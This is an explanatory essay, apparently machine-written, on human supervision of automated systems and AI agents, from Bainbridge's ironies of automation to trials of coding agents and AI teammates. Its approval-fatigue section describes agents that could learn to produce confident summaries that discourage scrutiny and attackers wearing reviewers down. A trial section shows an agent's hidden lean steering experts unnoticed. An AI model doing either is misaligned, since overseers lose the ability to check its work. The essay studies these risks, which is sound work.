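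Recent experiments with conversational systems are more encouraging about trust repair. In *Can “AI” Repair Trust?*, Konopka and Wiesche (2025) had a conversational agent misunderstand users or fail to understand them at all. Users trusted the agent more when it apologized or explained the error than when it attempted no repair, but asking them questions did not increase trust. In *Evaluation of Failure Communication Strategies for Trust Repair in Human-AI Collaboration*, Klein, Wurm and colleagues (2026) had participants build LEGO cars with instructions from a chat-based assistant. Participants trusted the assistant more when it told them about its mistakes, and telling them early tended to work better.

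Users in *Who's Sorry Now* (2025) generally preferred apologies that included an explanation, but disagreed about which kind suited a hallucination, in which a chatbot makes something up. The study tested a single scripted apology and measured preferences, so it can't show whether users would rely on the chatbot again.

These experiments leave open whether people should trust the machine again. An apology does not change *p*ₘ, so if it increases trust while the fault remains, it may only produce over-trust. A better repair would help the user estimate *p*ₘ. If a coding agent deletes the wrong file, its user needs to know whether the same thing could happen in other folders and whether anyone has fixed the cause. Any explanation also has to be true, and language models can write a plausible account of an error without identifying its cause.

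### Showing the machine's reasons

The drone re-routing experiment that Lyons and colleagues cite tested whether people still need trust when they can see the reason for a proposal. Chien, Lewis and colleagues (2020), in *Influence of Culture, Transparency, Trust, and Degree of Automation on Automation Use*, recruited 120 students each in the United States, Taiwan and Turkey. Each student guided five simulated drones clear of hazards and each other while looking for targets.

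In one condition, a button lit up when the software proposed a new route, but the student could not see the route or what was wrong with the old one. In another, the software also gave a "reason" by marking the predicted conflict on the map, without a written argument.

| | Proposal only | Proposal with the conflict marked |
|---|---|---|
| Average routes accepted, US and Turkish students | 5.47 | 13.18 |
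| Average routes accepted, Taiwanese students | 11.25 | 14.67 |
| Correlation between trust and acceptance, all students | 0.30 | 0.09 |

When students could see the conflict, acceptance of the planner's routes more than doubled among the American and Turkish students but rose by only about 30% among the Taiwanese students, who already accepted many routes without seeing the reason. Trust in the planner was also higher in this condition, but its link with acceptance was no longer statistically significant. The students probably needed trust less because they could judge each proposal by looking at the map.

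Greater compliance mostly helped. The conflict detector was right 90% of the time, and Chien and colleagues note that accepting every proposal would have prevented all dangerous encounters between drones but caused a few unnecessary detours. With the conflicts marked, drones spent less time dangerously close to each other, but they spent more time in hazard areas than they did with the proposals alone.

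The result may not apply to a chatbot that explains itself in words. Students could check a marked conflict against the drones' paths, but a fluent but false explanation might increase compliance just as much.

### Why more trust is the wrong target

Lee and See advise engineers to "design for appropriate trust not greater trust". The reliance rule shows why. Suppose a new interface raises everyone's estimate of a machine's accuracy by ten percentage points. Someone who had put it at 75% now puts it at 85% and starts relying on it. Using the numbers from the earlier example, they gain an average of 1 per task if the machine is really 85% accurate, but lose an average of 2 per task if it is really 70% accurate.

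Many features raise trust in this indiscriminate way. Lee and See cite research in which people relied more on a system that pointed out targets when its images were more realistic, and pilots were more likely to follow an aid's advice blindly when it included detailed pictures. A human-like voice or face can have a similar effect. Atkinson and Clark warn that trust-inducing behaviour becomes "dangerous and deceptive puppetry" if it does not accurately reflect the machine's state.

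Other features help people tell good output from bad. In an experiment that Lee and See describe, the display used brightness to show how reliable each source of information was, and participants gave more weight to the reliable ones. Designers can also show how a machine has performed in different situations, though Kargarnovin and colleagues caution that such cues should not add to the user's burden. Lee and See think a simpler, less capable machine may sometimes be better, if people can understand it well enough to know when to use it.

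To find out whether a change has worked, designers should count how often users accept the machine's wrong answers as well as its right ones. If users accept both more often, they trust the machine more but may be no better at telling when it is wrong.

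## What supervising a capable machine does to people

A supervisor can know exactly how often a machine fails and still be looking elsewhere when it does. They may also notice the failure but no longer remember how to do the job by hand. Both problems tend to get worse as the machine improves, because the supervisor has less to do.

The classic account of this problem is the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft cockpits. Designers often automate a process because they consider the human operator unreliable. They then leave the operator the tasks they could not automate, usually noticing that the automation has gone wrong, finding out why and taking over. These are the hardest parts of the job, and automation removes the everyday work that used to prepare people for them.

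Operators' physical skills fade without practice. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new setting with a few smooth adjustments, while a novice overshoots and has to keep correcting. After years of watching an automated plant, the experienced operator may handle it like a novice. Knowledge of how the plant behaves also fades, and Bainbridge thought classroom teaching was a poor substitute for using that knowledge.

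Operators also rely on a mental picture of the plant's current state. Bainbridge describes manual operators who came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to take over from a failing automatic system doesn't get this time to prepare.

Monitoring involves a further contradiction. A company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, then asks the operator to check those decisions. The computer may work too fast and weigh too many factors for anyone to follow, so the operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

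Bainbridge argued from examples and earlier research, and the machines she discussed followed fixed rules. She recognised that her argument applies less to operators who deal with frequent alarms, because they get plenty of practice. Operators get the least practice with machines that rarely need help, so she thought the most successful systems might need the most operator training.

### Checking less and following advice

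Complacency means checking a usually reliable machine too little to notice when it fails. In a 1993 experiment, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh tested what triggers it. Participants in a simplified flight simulator steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system dealt with engine malfunctions. They had to step in when the system missed one. For some participants, the system's reliability stayed constant. For others, the share of malfunctions it caught alternated every ten minutes between 87.5% and about 56%.

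After about 20 minutes, people whose automation had constant reliability were much worse at noticing its failures than people whose automation varied in reliability. But when monitoring was their only task, people noticed failures very well with either kind. Complacency therefore depended both on having other work to do and on the automation's reliability staying constant. It is often sensible to turn from a machine that seems to be working well to a job that needs attention, even though the word "complacency" suggests laziness.

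The result partly conflicts with Bainbridge's claim, based on older vigilance studies, that even motivated people cannot watch for rare events for more than about half an hour. The rarity of the events may explain the difference. The simulator's automation missed at least one malfunction in eight, so there was regularly something for people to find. Watching an agent that errs once in a thousand steps is closer to the situation Bainbridge had in mind.

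Automation bias means following a machine's advice instead of looking for evidence oneself. The advice itself triggers this bias, especially when it arrives before the person has formed a view. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave some participants in a simulated flight task an aid that was usually right, while others had only their gauges, which were always right. Participants with the aid responded to only 59% of the events it failed to mention, compared with 97% for those without it. When the aid recommended an action that the gauges contradicted, participants followed it about two-thirds of the time.

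Expertise does not reliably prevent this. An article in The Transmitter describes a study in which 50 professionals read mammograms with and without computer-aided detection. The six most skilled readers missed more of the difficult cancers when they had the aid. Six people are too few for a precise estimate, but the result is a reason not to assume that the best staff are unaffected.

### Losing track and taking over late

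The out-of-the-loop problem is the loss of awareness and skill in people who watch a process they no longer perform. Awareness can fade within a single session. Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, had people make navigation decisions with varying amounts of computer help, then took the help away. Those who had worked with full automation understood the situation less well than those who had worked by hand, and took longer to decide once on their own.

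People who passively supervise a machine remember less of what it does, because people remember best what they have had to think about. Automation can also hide the early signs of trouble. Bainbridge describes an automatic controller that keeps compensating for a growing fault, so the operator sees nothing unusual until the controller reaches its limit. She concluded that automatic systems should fail obviously.

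People supervising a machine are slow to take over from it because they have to work out what is happening before they can act sensibly. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, found that drivers in a simulator took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control when nothing urgent was happening. A car travelling at 70 mph covers about 800 metres in 25.7 seconds. Drivers probably react faster in an emergency, but a fast reaction from someone who has not grasped the situation may be wrong.

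### Losing skill

Skill loss takes longer to develop and comes from a lack of practice. The best-known recent evidence concerns colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths on the screen, but where doctors still performed some colonoscopies without it. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the centres introduced AI, and in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without it in the three months afterwards. The difference of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) is unlikely to be due to chance.

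However, the study was observational and did not randomly assign patients to the two periods, or to examinations with and without AI. The doctors also performed 734 colonoscopies with AI in the second period, which brought the total to 1,382, so they may have been busier or more tired. With AI they found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which is also below the original rate. Lost skill could have lowered both figures, but so could a change in the patients or the workload.

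Three months is also a short time for doctors who have done more than 2,000 colonoscopies to forget how to recognise a growth. They may instead have got used to waiting for the software to point growths out, and searched less carefully without it. The remedy depends on which happened, since careful searching might return within days while a lost skill would need retraining. A randomised trial that retested the doctors after a period without AI could distinguish the two.

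Trainees face a different risk. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, warn that people who learn a job with AI may never acquire the skills needed to supervise it. Bainbridge made a similar point about the first automated plants. Former manual operators ran them, but the next generation would not have that experience.

### Better routine work, worse recovery

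Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) combined 18 experiments on these effects in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*. As automation took over more of a task, routine performance improved and workload fell, but people became less aware of the situation and coped worse after the automation failed. These costs were most likely to appear once the automation not only analysed information but also started to choose what to do. They are therefore more likely with a coding agent that decides which files to change than with a map that marks traffic jams.

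The experiments can't settle whether the trade is worthwhile in a particular workplace, because that depends on how often the machine fails and how much its failures cost. Suppose a machine errs once in 100 cases and its supervisor misses 20% of the errors. Its replacement errs only once in 1,000 cases, but the supervisor has become less watchful and misses 60%. Multiplying the error rate by the miss rate gives the share of cases in which an error gets through:

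- **Older machine:** 0.01 × 0.20 = 0.002, or 0.2%
- **Newer machine:** 0.001 × 0.60 = 0.0006, or 0.06%

In 100,000 cases, 200 errors get past the supervisor of the older machine and 60 get past the supervisor of the newer one. Inattention alone could not reverse this result, because the newer machine makes only 100 errors in total.

The newer machine can still do more harm if its errors are more serious. The harm is equal when a missed error costs about 3.3 times as much with the newer machine as with the older one (200/60). If a missed error costs £1,000 on average with the older machine and £5,000 with the newer one, the older machine's 200 missed errors cost £200,000 and the newer machine's 60 cost £300,000.

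An increase of that size is quite possible. Engineers tend to fix the common, simple errors first, and the remaining errors often come from unusual situations in which the supervisor also has little experience. Organisations also give more important work to a machine with a good record. And if nobody expects an error, it may do damage for longer before anyone finds it.

### The Patriot shootings

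During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries, which track and shoot down incoming missiles, destroyed two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. Soldiers were supervising the system both times.

On 23 March, a battery in Kuwait detected a British Tornado jet returning from a mission. The battery's software classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The battery also sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft should answer, but got no reply. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired at the jet.

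A British military inquiry found that the software's criteria for identifying such missiles were too broad. Instructors had trained the crew to react quickly and trust the system, but had given them little practice in recognising false alarms. The battery also lacked communication links through which other units might have corrected the mistake. The inquiry concluded that the software would probably have reclassified the jet if the crew had waited a little longer.

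The second shooting, of a US Navy Hornet on 2 April, involved a different kind of confusion. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), commanders had by then ordered crews to keep their launchers on standby. When a missile seemed to appear on the display, an officer told a battery to ready its launchers. The battery was still in automatic mode, so it fired without an order as soon as the launchers were ready.

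The US Defense Science Board reviewed Patriot's performance in 2005 and found that its largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack. But in Iraq, Patriot batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Almost everything in the sky was friendly, so even a low rate of misclassification was dangerous.

The Tornado's crew might have survived if the soldiers had been more sceptical, but it is unfair to blame simple inattention. The soldiers had about a minute to check the software's output, and most of the information they could check it against came from the same software. To be useful, a supervisor needs some independent way to tell when the machine is wrong.

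### Experts who follow an agent's lean

The question Patriot's software got wrong had a right answer, but much expert work involves choosing between reasonable options. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that in such work the agent writes the code and offers advice while the expert makes the decisions that matter. Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin's *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, a randomised trial that Anthropic published in October 2026, tested this assumption on 50 professionals who estimate the effects of policies from data.

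Each participant worked with the coding agent Claude Code to analyse an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative, then recommended whether to expand the programme or end it. The analysis required participants to make four decisions, each between two defensible options. One was whether to measure productivity as crop yield per hectare or as yield relative to operating costs. For each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to argue for that option honestly and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

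Participants went with the agent's lean on 86% of the analytical decisions, where chance would give 50%. If 86% choose an option when the agent favours it and 14% choose it when the agent favours the alternative, the coin flip has changed the choice by 72 percentage points. Herdagdelen and colleagues had planned four such comparisons:

| Outcome | Effect of the agent's lean |
|---|---|
| Choice on the four analytical decisions | 72 points (*p* < 0.001) |
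| Switching away from a side already taken | 53 points (*p* < 0.001) |
| Final recommendation | 17 points (*p* = 0.069) |
| Recommendation that conflicts with the participant's own estimate | 23 points (*p* = 0.110) |

The agent's lean on the final recommendation had no statistically significant effect, but its earlier leans had already shaped the analysis. In an unplanned analysis, Herdagdelen and colleagues correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations from the agent's leans alone, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation.

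Both options were defensible, so participants made no error by following the agent's lean, and the 86% rate at which they did so is not a rate of automation bias in the usual sense. They may have found the agent's arguments persuasive or just gone along with them, and the evidence suggests some of each. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German article about the trial, reports that people who had already taken a side switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed, which suggests persuasion. But on 39% of decisions, participants neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. The agent also rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose the other option.

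Participants' accounts were a poor guide to the agent's influence. When they justified their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) concludes that asking people how much they relied on AI gives an incomplete picture. This problem long predates AI. The Transmitter also describes an experiment in which manipulated listing prices influenced experienced estate agents as much as students. The students admitted this, but most of the estate agents said they had relied on their professional judgement.

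The agent also improved the work in ways that people could check. *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it. The median time fell from 90 minutes to 65. An organisation that banned the agent to protect its analysts' independence could therefore end up with much worse analyses.

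Several features of the trial may have increased the agent's influence. The agent had explicit instructions to take a side, and participants knew the statistical methods but were new to farming. Nearly a third had at most two years of professional experience, although IT之家 reports that neither experience nor self-rated expertise reliably reduced the effect. Herdagdelen and colleagues registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started.

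Agents usually have preferences even when they aren't instructed to favor an option. KIberblick reports that an agent with no assigned lean chose the same five options in 91% of runs. The trial assigned leans by coin flip, which spread them evenly across participants. In ordinary use, the agent would lean the same way for everyone, so ten analysts who used it and reached the same conclusion might provide little more evidence than one.

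### Approving what an agent does

People who have to approve an agent's every action may stop reading the requests, a problem known as approval fatigue. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites warnings about this problem from Perplexity and Anthropic. Researchers at Google DeepMind expect attackers to exploit approval fatigue by wearing reviewers down or showing them harmless-looking summaries.

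Usage data confirm that people stop approving each step, though it is less clear that they stop supervising. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers Claude Code, where manual approval is the default. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between the agent starting and stopping) compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving every action to watching and stepping in when necessary.

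That reading is plausible, but the figures also fit others. A person who has switched off approval prompts can no longer use them to reject an action, so they have to interrupt more often to keep the same control. Many interruptions are also unrelated to catching mistakes. About a third supplied missing context or corrections, while 17% occurred because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Interruption rates don't measure how many errors users missed, which researchers would need to know to judge the quality of supervision.

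People also seem to supervise agents less closely on harder tasks. Anthropic found signs of human involvement in 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. Complex tasks have more steps, which makes it less practical to check each one. Only about 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible, so reviewers could in principle concentrate on those.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". They also describe a possible feedback loop. If a company trains its agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve anything that reads smoothly, then training will reward agents for confident summaries that discourage scrutiny. This loop is a hypothesis, and much of the evidence for lasting damage from AI agents comes from self-reports and studies of other kinds of AI. One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and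 colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent's user has to keep track of a plan while the agent carries it out.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Giving people some of the work back is one of the better-supported remedies. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period each shift, or practise on a simulator where that was impractical. In *Effects of Shifts in the Level of Automation on Operator Performance*, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues discuss a more flexible version, adaptive automation, in which tasks move between person and machine during the work. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy tested this in a flight simulator in 1996 and found that people who took over the automated task for ten minutes in the middle of a session noticed more failures after the automation resumed. Mitchell and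 colleagues also want people who supervise agents to do the underlying job regularly without AI, but nobody has shown how much practice a programmer, for instance, would need.

Seeing automation fail during training also helps. In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) trained people to diagnose faults with an automatic aid. Those who had seen it give wrong diagnoses in training later checked its advice more thoroughly than those who had only been told it could be wrong. Even so, some of those who had seen it fail followed a wrong diagnosis when one came up.

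Organisations can continue this exposure on the job by planting known errors in a machine's output and recording whether supervisors find them. Airport security software already does something similar by inserting images of imaginary weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags. Bainbridge opposed deliberately making a computer fail more often, because operators would stop trusting it. Telling people straight after they respond that an error was planted should reduce that loss of trust, since they can then ignore the error when judging the machine's reliability.

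Another remedy is to make people think before they see the machine's answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared several such designs with ordinary AI explanations in a task about choosing healthier ingredients. In one, people had to make their own choice first, and in another they had to wait for the advice. The designs reduced acceptance of wrong AI advice, but people liked them less. Those who enjoy effortful thinking benefited most.

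Anthropic's trial gives a reason for caution about asking people to commit to a side first. Participants who had already taken a side still switched most of the time when the agent disagreed, even though a coin flip had determined the agent's position. Herdagdelen and colleagues also suggested that the agent give the best argument for each option, which would directly correct the one-sided information, but their trial did not test this.

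Companies are trying to make agents' requests for permission fewer and more useful. Microsoft wants to refer only high-impact or uncertain actions to people. Mitchell and colleagues suggest having software check whatever does not need judgement, and letting the agent finish a logical unit of work before a person reviews all the changes together. These ideas follow sensibly from the research on attention, but they need testing with agents. Reviewing 40 related edits at once could give a developer a better view of the agent's plan, or there could be too much to read.

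Mitchell and colleagues also propose monitoring the supervisors. A company could look for reviewers whose approval times keep falling while the changes they review get more complex. This would help find people who need a break or a smaller workload, but it is also a form of workplace surveillance. Reviewers who know about the measure could avoid being flagged by leaving a change open without reading it.

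None of these remedies can help if there is too little time to act. Bainbridge thought that an operator might have time to work out the problem if a failure lasted several minutes, and that well-practised emergency responses could give the operator more time in somewhat faster failures. For failures that happen within seconds, she concluded that designers must provide a reliable automatic response at whatever cost, and that they should not build the system if they cannot provide one and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable.

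## How people and machines coordinate their work

A supervisor mainly has to notice when a machine goes wrong. Someone who shares a job with a machine also has to fit their own work around what the machine is doing, even when the tasks are clearly divided. Suppose one person plans a drone's route, a program flies the drone, and a second person takes photographs from it. The photographer can't set the camera without knowing how high the drone will fly, and the program shouldn't fly on until the photographer has a good picture.

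*Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) explains the gap with a comparison from Herbert Clark's research on language. A musician playing a duet has to follow their partner and let their partner follow them, which they don't have to do in a solo, even though the playing may seem the same.

### Common ground

Partners coordinate with the help of common ground, the knowledge that they share and know they share. In *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player" in Joint Human-Agent Activity*, Klein, Woods and colleagues (2004) use an army exercise they observed to show why partners need to know what they share. An important event appeared on a large display that the whole staff could see, but the brigade commander could not tell whether one of his officers had noticed it, so he called the officer to check.

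Much of a team's common ground is a shared understanding of what is finished, what comes next, who is doing it and whether anyone is stuck. Klein, Feltovich and colleagues (2004) argue in *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity* that joint work depends on partners being able to predict each other. People who have worked together for years can do this from experience, while organisations with high staff turnover rely on written procedures. A software agent that keeps no memory between sessions starts each one without that experience, so it probably needs written procedures too.

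Joint work also rests on what Klein and colleagues call the Basic Compact, a usually unspoken agreement to keep working together and to warn the others before dropping out. For example, a driver rushing someone to hospital may break the rules of the road, but can turn on the emergency lights to warn other drivers that they can no longer predict what the car will do. In 2004, Klein and colleagues thought that no existing or foreseeable machine could fully enter into this kind of agreement.

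Every update takes time to send and read, so partners can't share everything. Johnson and colleagues propose that the dependencies in the work determine what belongs in the common ground. The photographer needs to know the drone's height because the camera settings depend on it, but can usually ignore its fuel level.

### Observability, predictability and directability

*Ten Challenges* lists ten demands a machine must meet to work as a team player. Johnson and colleagues group eight of them under three requirements, which apply to both the person and the machine.

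Observability means that partners can see and understand the relevant parts of each other's state. When ice forms on one wing of an aircraft, the automation can correct for the uneven lift without showing the crew that anything is wrong. As with the industrial controllers Bainbridge described, the crew may notice nothing until the automation is close to its limit, and then take over too late or unprepared. The usual solution is an alarm at a fixed threshold, but Klein and colleagues point out that such alarms tend to go off either too early and too often, or too late.

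Predictability means that each partner can anticipate the other's actions well enough to plan its own. Highly automated flight management systems have left airline pilots wondering what the system was doing, why, and what it would do next. Designers often want machines to adapt to their users' habits, but this may also make the machines harder for users to predict.

Directability means that each partner can change what the other is doing as conditions and priorities change. Johnson and colleagues cite a field study by Stubbs, Hinds and Wettergreen in which scientists worked remotely with a robot in a desert. Only the robot could take certain actions, and the scientists had no authority over it in those situations. Klein and colleagues suggest using rules that people can change while a system is running, so that they can restrict an agent as soon as it starts to perform badly.

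A machine that reports everything it does is observable in principle, but its partner may miss an important message among the rest. Johnson and colleagues therefore tell designers to provide only as much of each quality as is needed to support the dependencies in the work.

### A software pilot in a team of three

The drone team described above comes from a long series of laboratory experiments. *Synthetic Teammates as Team Players* (Cooke, Demir and McNeese, 2016) reports what happened when software took over the pilot's job. A navigator, a pilot and a photographer had 40 minutes to photograph 11 or 12 targets from a simulated drone, and could communicate only by text chat. For each target, the navigator sent the pilot the details, the pilot and the photographer agreed on height and speed, and the photographer told the others when the picture was good.

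Cooke and colleagues first tested whether people would behave differently just because they thought the pilot was software. A person flew the drone in all 20 teams, but the experimenters told half of the teams that the pilot was a computer. The two groups got similar mission scores. People who had been told that the pilot was a computer rated it as a better team member and were more eager to work with it again. They also sent more suggestions, 696 compared with 511, but the difference was not statistically significant. Cooke and colleagues interpret the extra suggestions as a need to control a machine. When asked later, 90% of the people in this group said they had suspected that the pilot was human, though being asked may have given them the idea.

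The main experiment used a real software pilot, built on a computer model of human memory and skill. It had a vocabulary of 58,000 words but still had trouble with the variety of ways people write, so its partners received templates for their messages. Cooke and colleagues compared three kinds of team:

- **Software pilot:** the program flew the drone for two recruited participants.
- **Novice pilot:** all three members were recruited participants.
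- **Expert pilot:** an experimenter flew the drone and followed a script for asking for information and passing it on at the right time.

The 30 teams included 70 recruited participants, which means that ten teams had a novice pilot and the other 20 had one of the other two kinds. Each team flew five missions, starting each with 1,000 points and losing points for faults such as missed targets and time spent in a state of alarm.

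| Average | Software pilot | Novice pilot | Expert pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team's mission score | 293 | 249 | 398 |
| Pilot's own score | 608 | 765 | 854 |
| Efficiency in processing each target | 820 | 866 | 939 |
| Observers' rating of teamwork (1 to 5) | 2.2 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| Status updates | 14.9 | 19.3 | 25.5 |
| Repeated requests | 0.71 | 0.47 | 0.41 |

Teams with the software had significantly worse target scores than teams with a novice. These scores depend on how long a team spends at a target before it gets a good photograph. The two kinds of team did not differ significantly in their mission scores, so the software would seem a satisfactory replacement for a novice if only those scores were considered.

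The software averaged a score of 889 in 120 test runs flying the drone with simple programs as its partners. This was more than the human novices scored, but the software's average fell to 608 with human partners. Technical failures caused some of the drop. The software sometimes stopped responding, so Cooke and colleagues had to estimate four missing mission scores. But they had also predicted that the software would do better independently than as a team player.

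As a human team matures, members ask for less information because their teammates learn to send it unprompted. In teams with a novice pilot, questions about other members' status fell from 14.2 in the first mission to 7.4 in the last. In teams with the software pilot, they stayed almost constant, at 5.5 and 5.8, while members sent fewer updates and repeated requests more often. Cooke and colleagues conclude that these teams relied more on asking for information than on offering it, and that their coordination never matured.

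The first part of that conclusion needs qualifying, because the teams with software asked fewer questions than the others from the start. More accurately, they exchanged less information of both kinds and did not get into the habit of anticipating each other's needs. A person who gets no unprompted updates has little reason to start sending them, especially to a partner that can process only set phrases. The totals combine messages from all three members, though, so part of the shortage came from the software sending so few messages.

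The expert's teams give the best reason to think that one member's habits spread to the others. Their other two members were as inexperienced as the other participants, yet these were the only teams whose mission scores rose significantly over time. The expert also flew better than the other pilots, so communication can't explain all of the improvement. McNeese, Demir and colleagues later published the three-way comparison in a journal article, *Teaming With a Synthetic Teammate* (2018).

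Making an agent talk more does not necessarily bring a human-AI team's communication up to the level of an all-human team's. In *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (2025), an AI member spoke more often and for longer than its human partners, but the mixed teams still communicated less overall than all-human teams.

### Working out what the interface must show

Johnson and colleagues offer a method for turning these requirements for a good partner into something an engineer can build. It starts from interdependence, which they divide into two kinds. A hard dependency exists when one member can't do something without another, as when a robot needs someone to open a door. A soft dependency exists when help is optional but useful, as when a colleague mentions that it has started to rain. Designers tend to plan for hard dependencies, but Johnson and colleagues think soft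 dependencies often separate great teams from good ones.

Their method has five steps:

1. Break the task into small steps and list what each one requires, including knowledge and perception as well as physical ability.
2. Mark how well each team member could do each step: reliably, unreliably, only in part, or not at all.
3. Mark what the other members could add: essential help, greater reliability, greater efficiency, or nothing.
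4. Choose which of these combinations to support, and work out what the partners would need to see, predict and change in each case.
5. Build the system, then check whether a change to one step has removed help that another step needs.

Johnson and colleagues used the method in the Virtual Robotics Challenge, a 2013 competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA. Each team remotely operated a simulated humanoid robot over a connection with a delay of at least half a second. One task was to pick up a hose, attach it to a spigot and turn on a valve. The following table simplifies their analysis of picking up the hose.

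| Step | Robot | Operator | What the system needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise the hose | Cannot | Can | Sensor data for the operator, and a way to tell the robot where the hose is |
| Walk without falling | Can | Can add little, because of the delay | Reliable walking software |
| Position the hand | Can, but unreliably | Can, but unreliably | A preview of the arm's movement, and a way to correct it |
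| Check the grip | Cannot | Can | A view that the hand does not block |

For the first row, the team built a virtual hose that the operator could drag onto the real hose in the robot's camera picture, which gave the robot the real hose's position. If the robot's estimate of its own position then drifted, the virtual hose slid away from the real one on the screen, so the operator could see the error and drag the virtual hose back. For the third row, the team built a virtual arm that showed where the real arm would go, in green if it could reach that position and red if it couldn't. For the fourth, they let the operator look at a three-dimensional model of the scene from any angle.

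The fifth step of the method proved useful when the team tried to automate the grasp. They recorded a successful attempt as a script and had the robot replay it. The replay kept failing because the robot couldn't check its own grip and the script gave the operator no chance to do so. The team then made the script pause before each action and display what was coming. This made the script observable and predictable, but an operator who saw a mistake coming could only abandon it and record another. In the final version, the operator could also alter, repeat or skip any action, which made the script directable.

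The robot ran 50 scripts during the five hose attempts in the competition, and half of them needed no intervention. Eight failed, but the operator recovered each time. The operator gave 99% of arm commands through the virtual arm, but according to Johnson and colleagues, the team would have failed three of the five attempts without the older controls for individual joints.

Their team won with 52 points, against 39 for the runner-up. DARPA had limited the teams' bandwidth to encourage autonomous solutions, and the winners accepted a penalty for using more of it so that the operator could stay involved. The victory is weak evidence for the method, because the 26 teams also differed in their walking software and operators, among other things. Johnson and colleagues accept that a creative designer might have come up with the same features without the method. The record of what the operator did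 is more persuasive, because it shows how often the robot needed the kinds of help that the analysis had identified.

A developer could draw up a similar table for a coding agent. Suppose the agent can write a change to a database but doesn't know that the finance team runs its reports at midnight. The developer knows this, so the agent needs to show when it plans to make the change, and the developer needs to be able to reschedule it. A list of edited files would not show this timing. Designers could list the steps of the hose task beforehand, but an agent with an open-ended goal chooses many of its own steps. Designers would probably have to analyse types of action, such as deleting data or contacting customers, instead of a fixed sequence.

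### An AI member in a rescue decision

The software pilot needed templates, but current language models can follow an ordinary conversation. *The Social Cost of an AI Teammate* (Nia Nixon and colleagues, July 2026) tested experimentally how such a model affects conversation among the people in a group. According to SmarterArticles' *The Loudest Voice in the Room* (2026), students at the University of California, Irvine, had about 18 minutes to decide by text chat whether to send rescuers to a climber stranded near a summit as a storm approached. Midway through, they learned that the climber had ignored weather warnings.

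Seventeen groups had three students. The other 16 had two students and an AI member called "Clever Lamarr", which ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and was instructed to behave as a peer. Nixon and colleagues used software to measure how far each message built on earlier ones and how much new information it contained.

The AI was the most talkative member in each of the 16 groups it joined, but its messages contained less new information than the students' did. Students in those groups responded less to their teammates' contributions than students in all-student groups did (an average score of 0.065, compared with 0.098), and others took up their ideas less (0.068, compared with 0.099). They also felt that influence was less equally shared and reported a lower sense of belonging (4.58, compared with 5.27), though the difference in belonging was borderline significant. The more an AI dominated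 its group's conversation, the less valued the students felt (*r* = −0.52, from only 16 groups).

Too few messages hurt the software pilot's teams, while the AI in this study sent the students many messages with little information. Both agents were poor at judging what their partners needed to know.

Nixon and colleagues found no sign that the gap grew during the session, and concluded that the negative social effect was immediate. But a study this small could easily miss a gradual change, and an 18-minute session leaves little time for one. The study also can't show whether a group would adapt over several weeks.

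The comparison was randomised, so it can show that replacing a third student with this AI changed how the students interacted, but not how much of the change came from the AI's presence and how much from the missing student. A student in a mixed group had one human partner instead of two, which could by itself alter how much people respond to each other and how much they feel they belong. Adding groups of two students without an AI would help separate these explanations.

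In *A Critical Analysis of "The Social Cost of an AI Teammate"*, Graffius (2026) raises several other objections. The experiment used one small model with a fixed personality and very short messages, in groups of strangers with no assigned roles. It also lacked a strong measure of decision quality, so the students may have felt less connected but decided just as well. The experiment didn't vary how much the AI talked, so it can't show whether a quieter one would have done less harm.

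*Evaluating the Participation of Proactive Scouting Agents in Real-time Human Team Meetings* (November 2026) reports an experiment in which agents added to groups of four people produced 18% of the conversation, and the people took part as much as they did without the agents. The agents joined a full group instead of taking a person's place, which avoids the main weakness of the rescue experiment. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because people can talk just as much while responding to each other less.

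### A shared agent in the workplace

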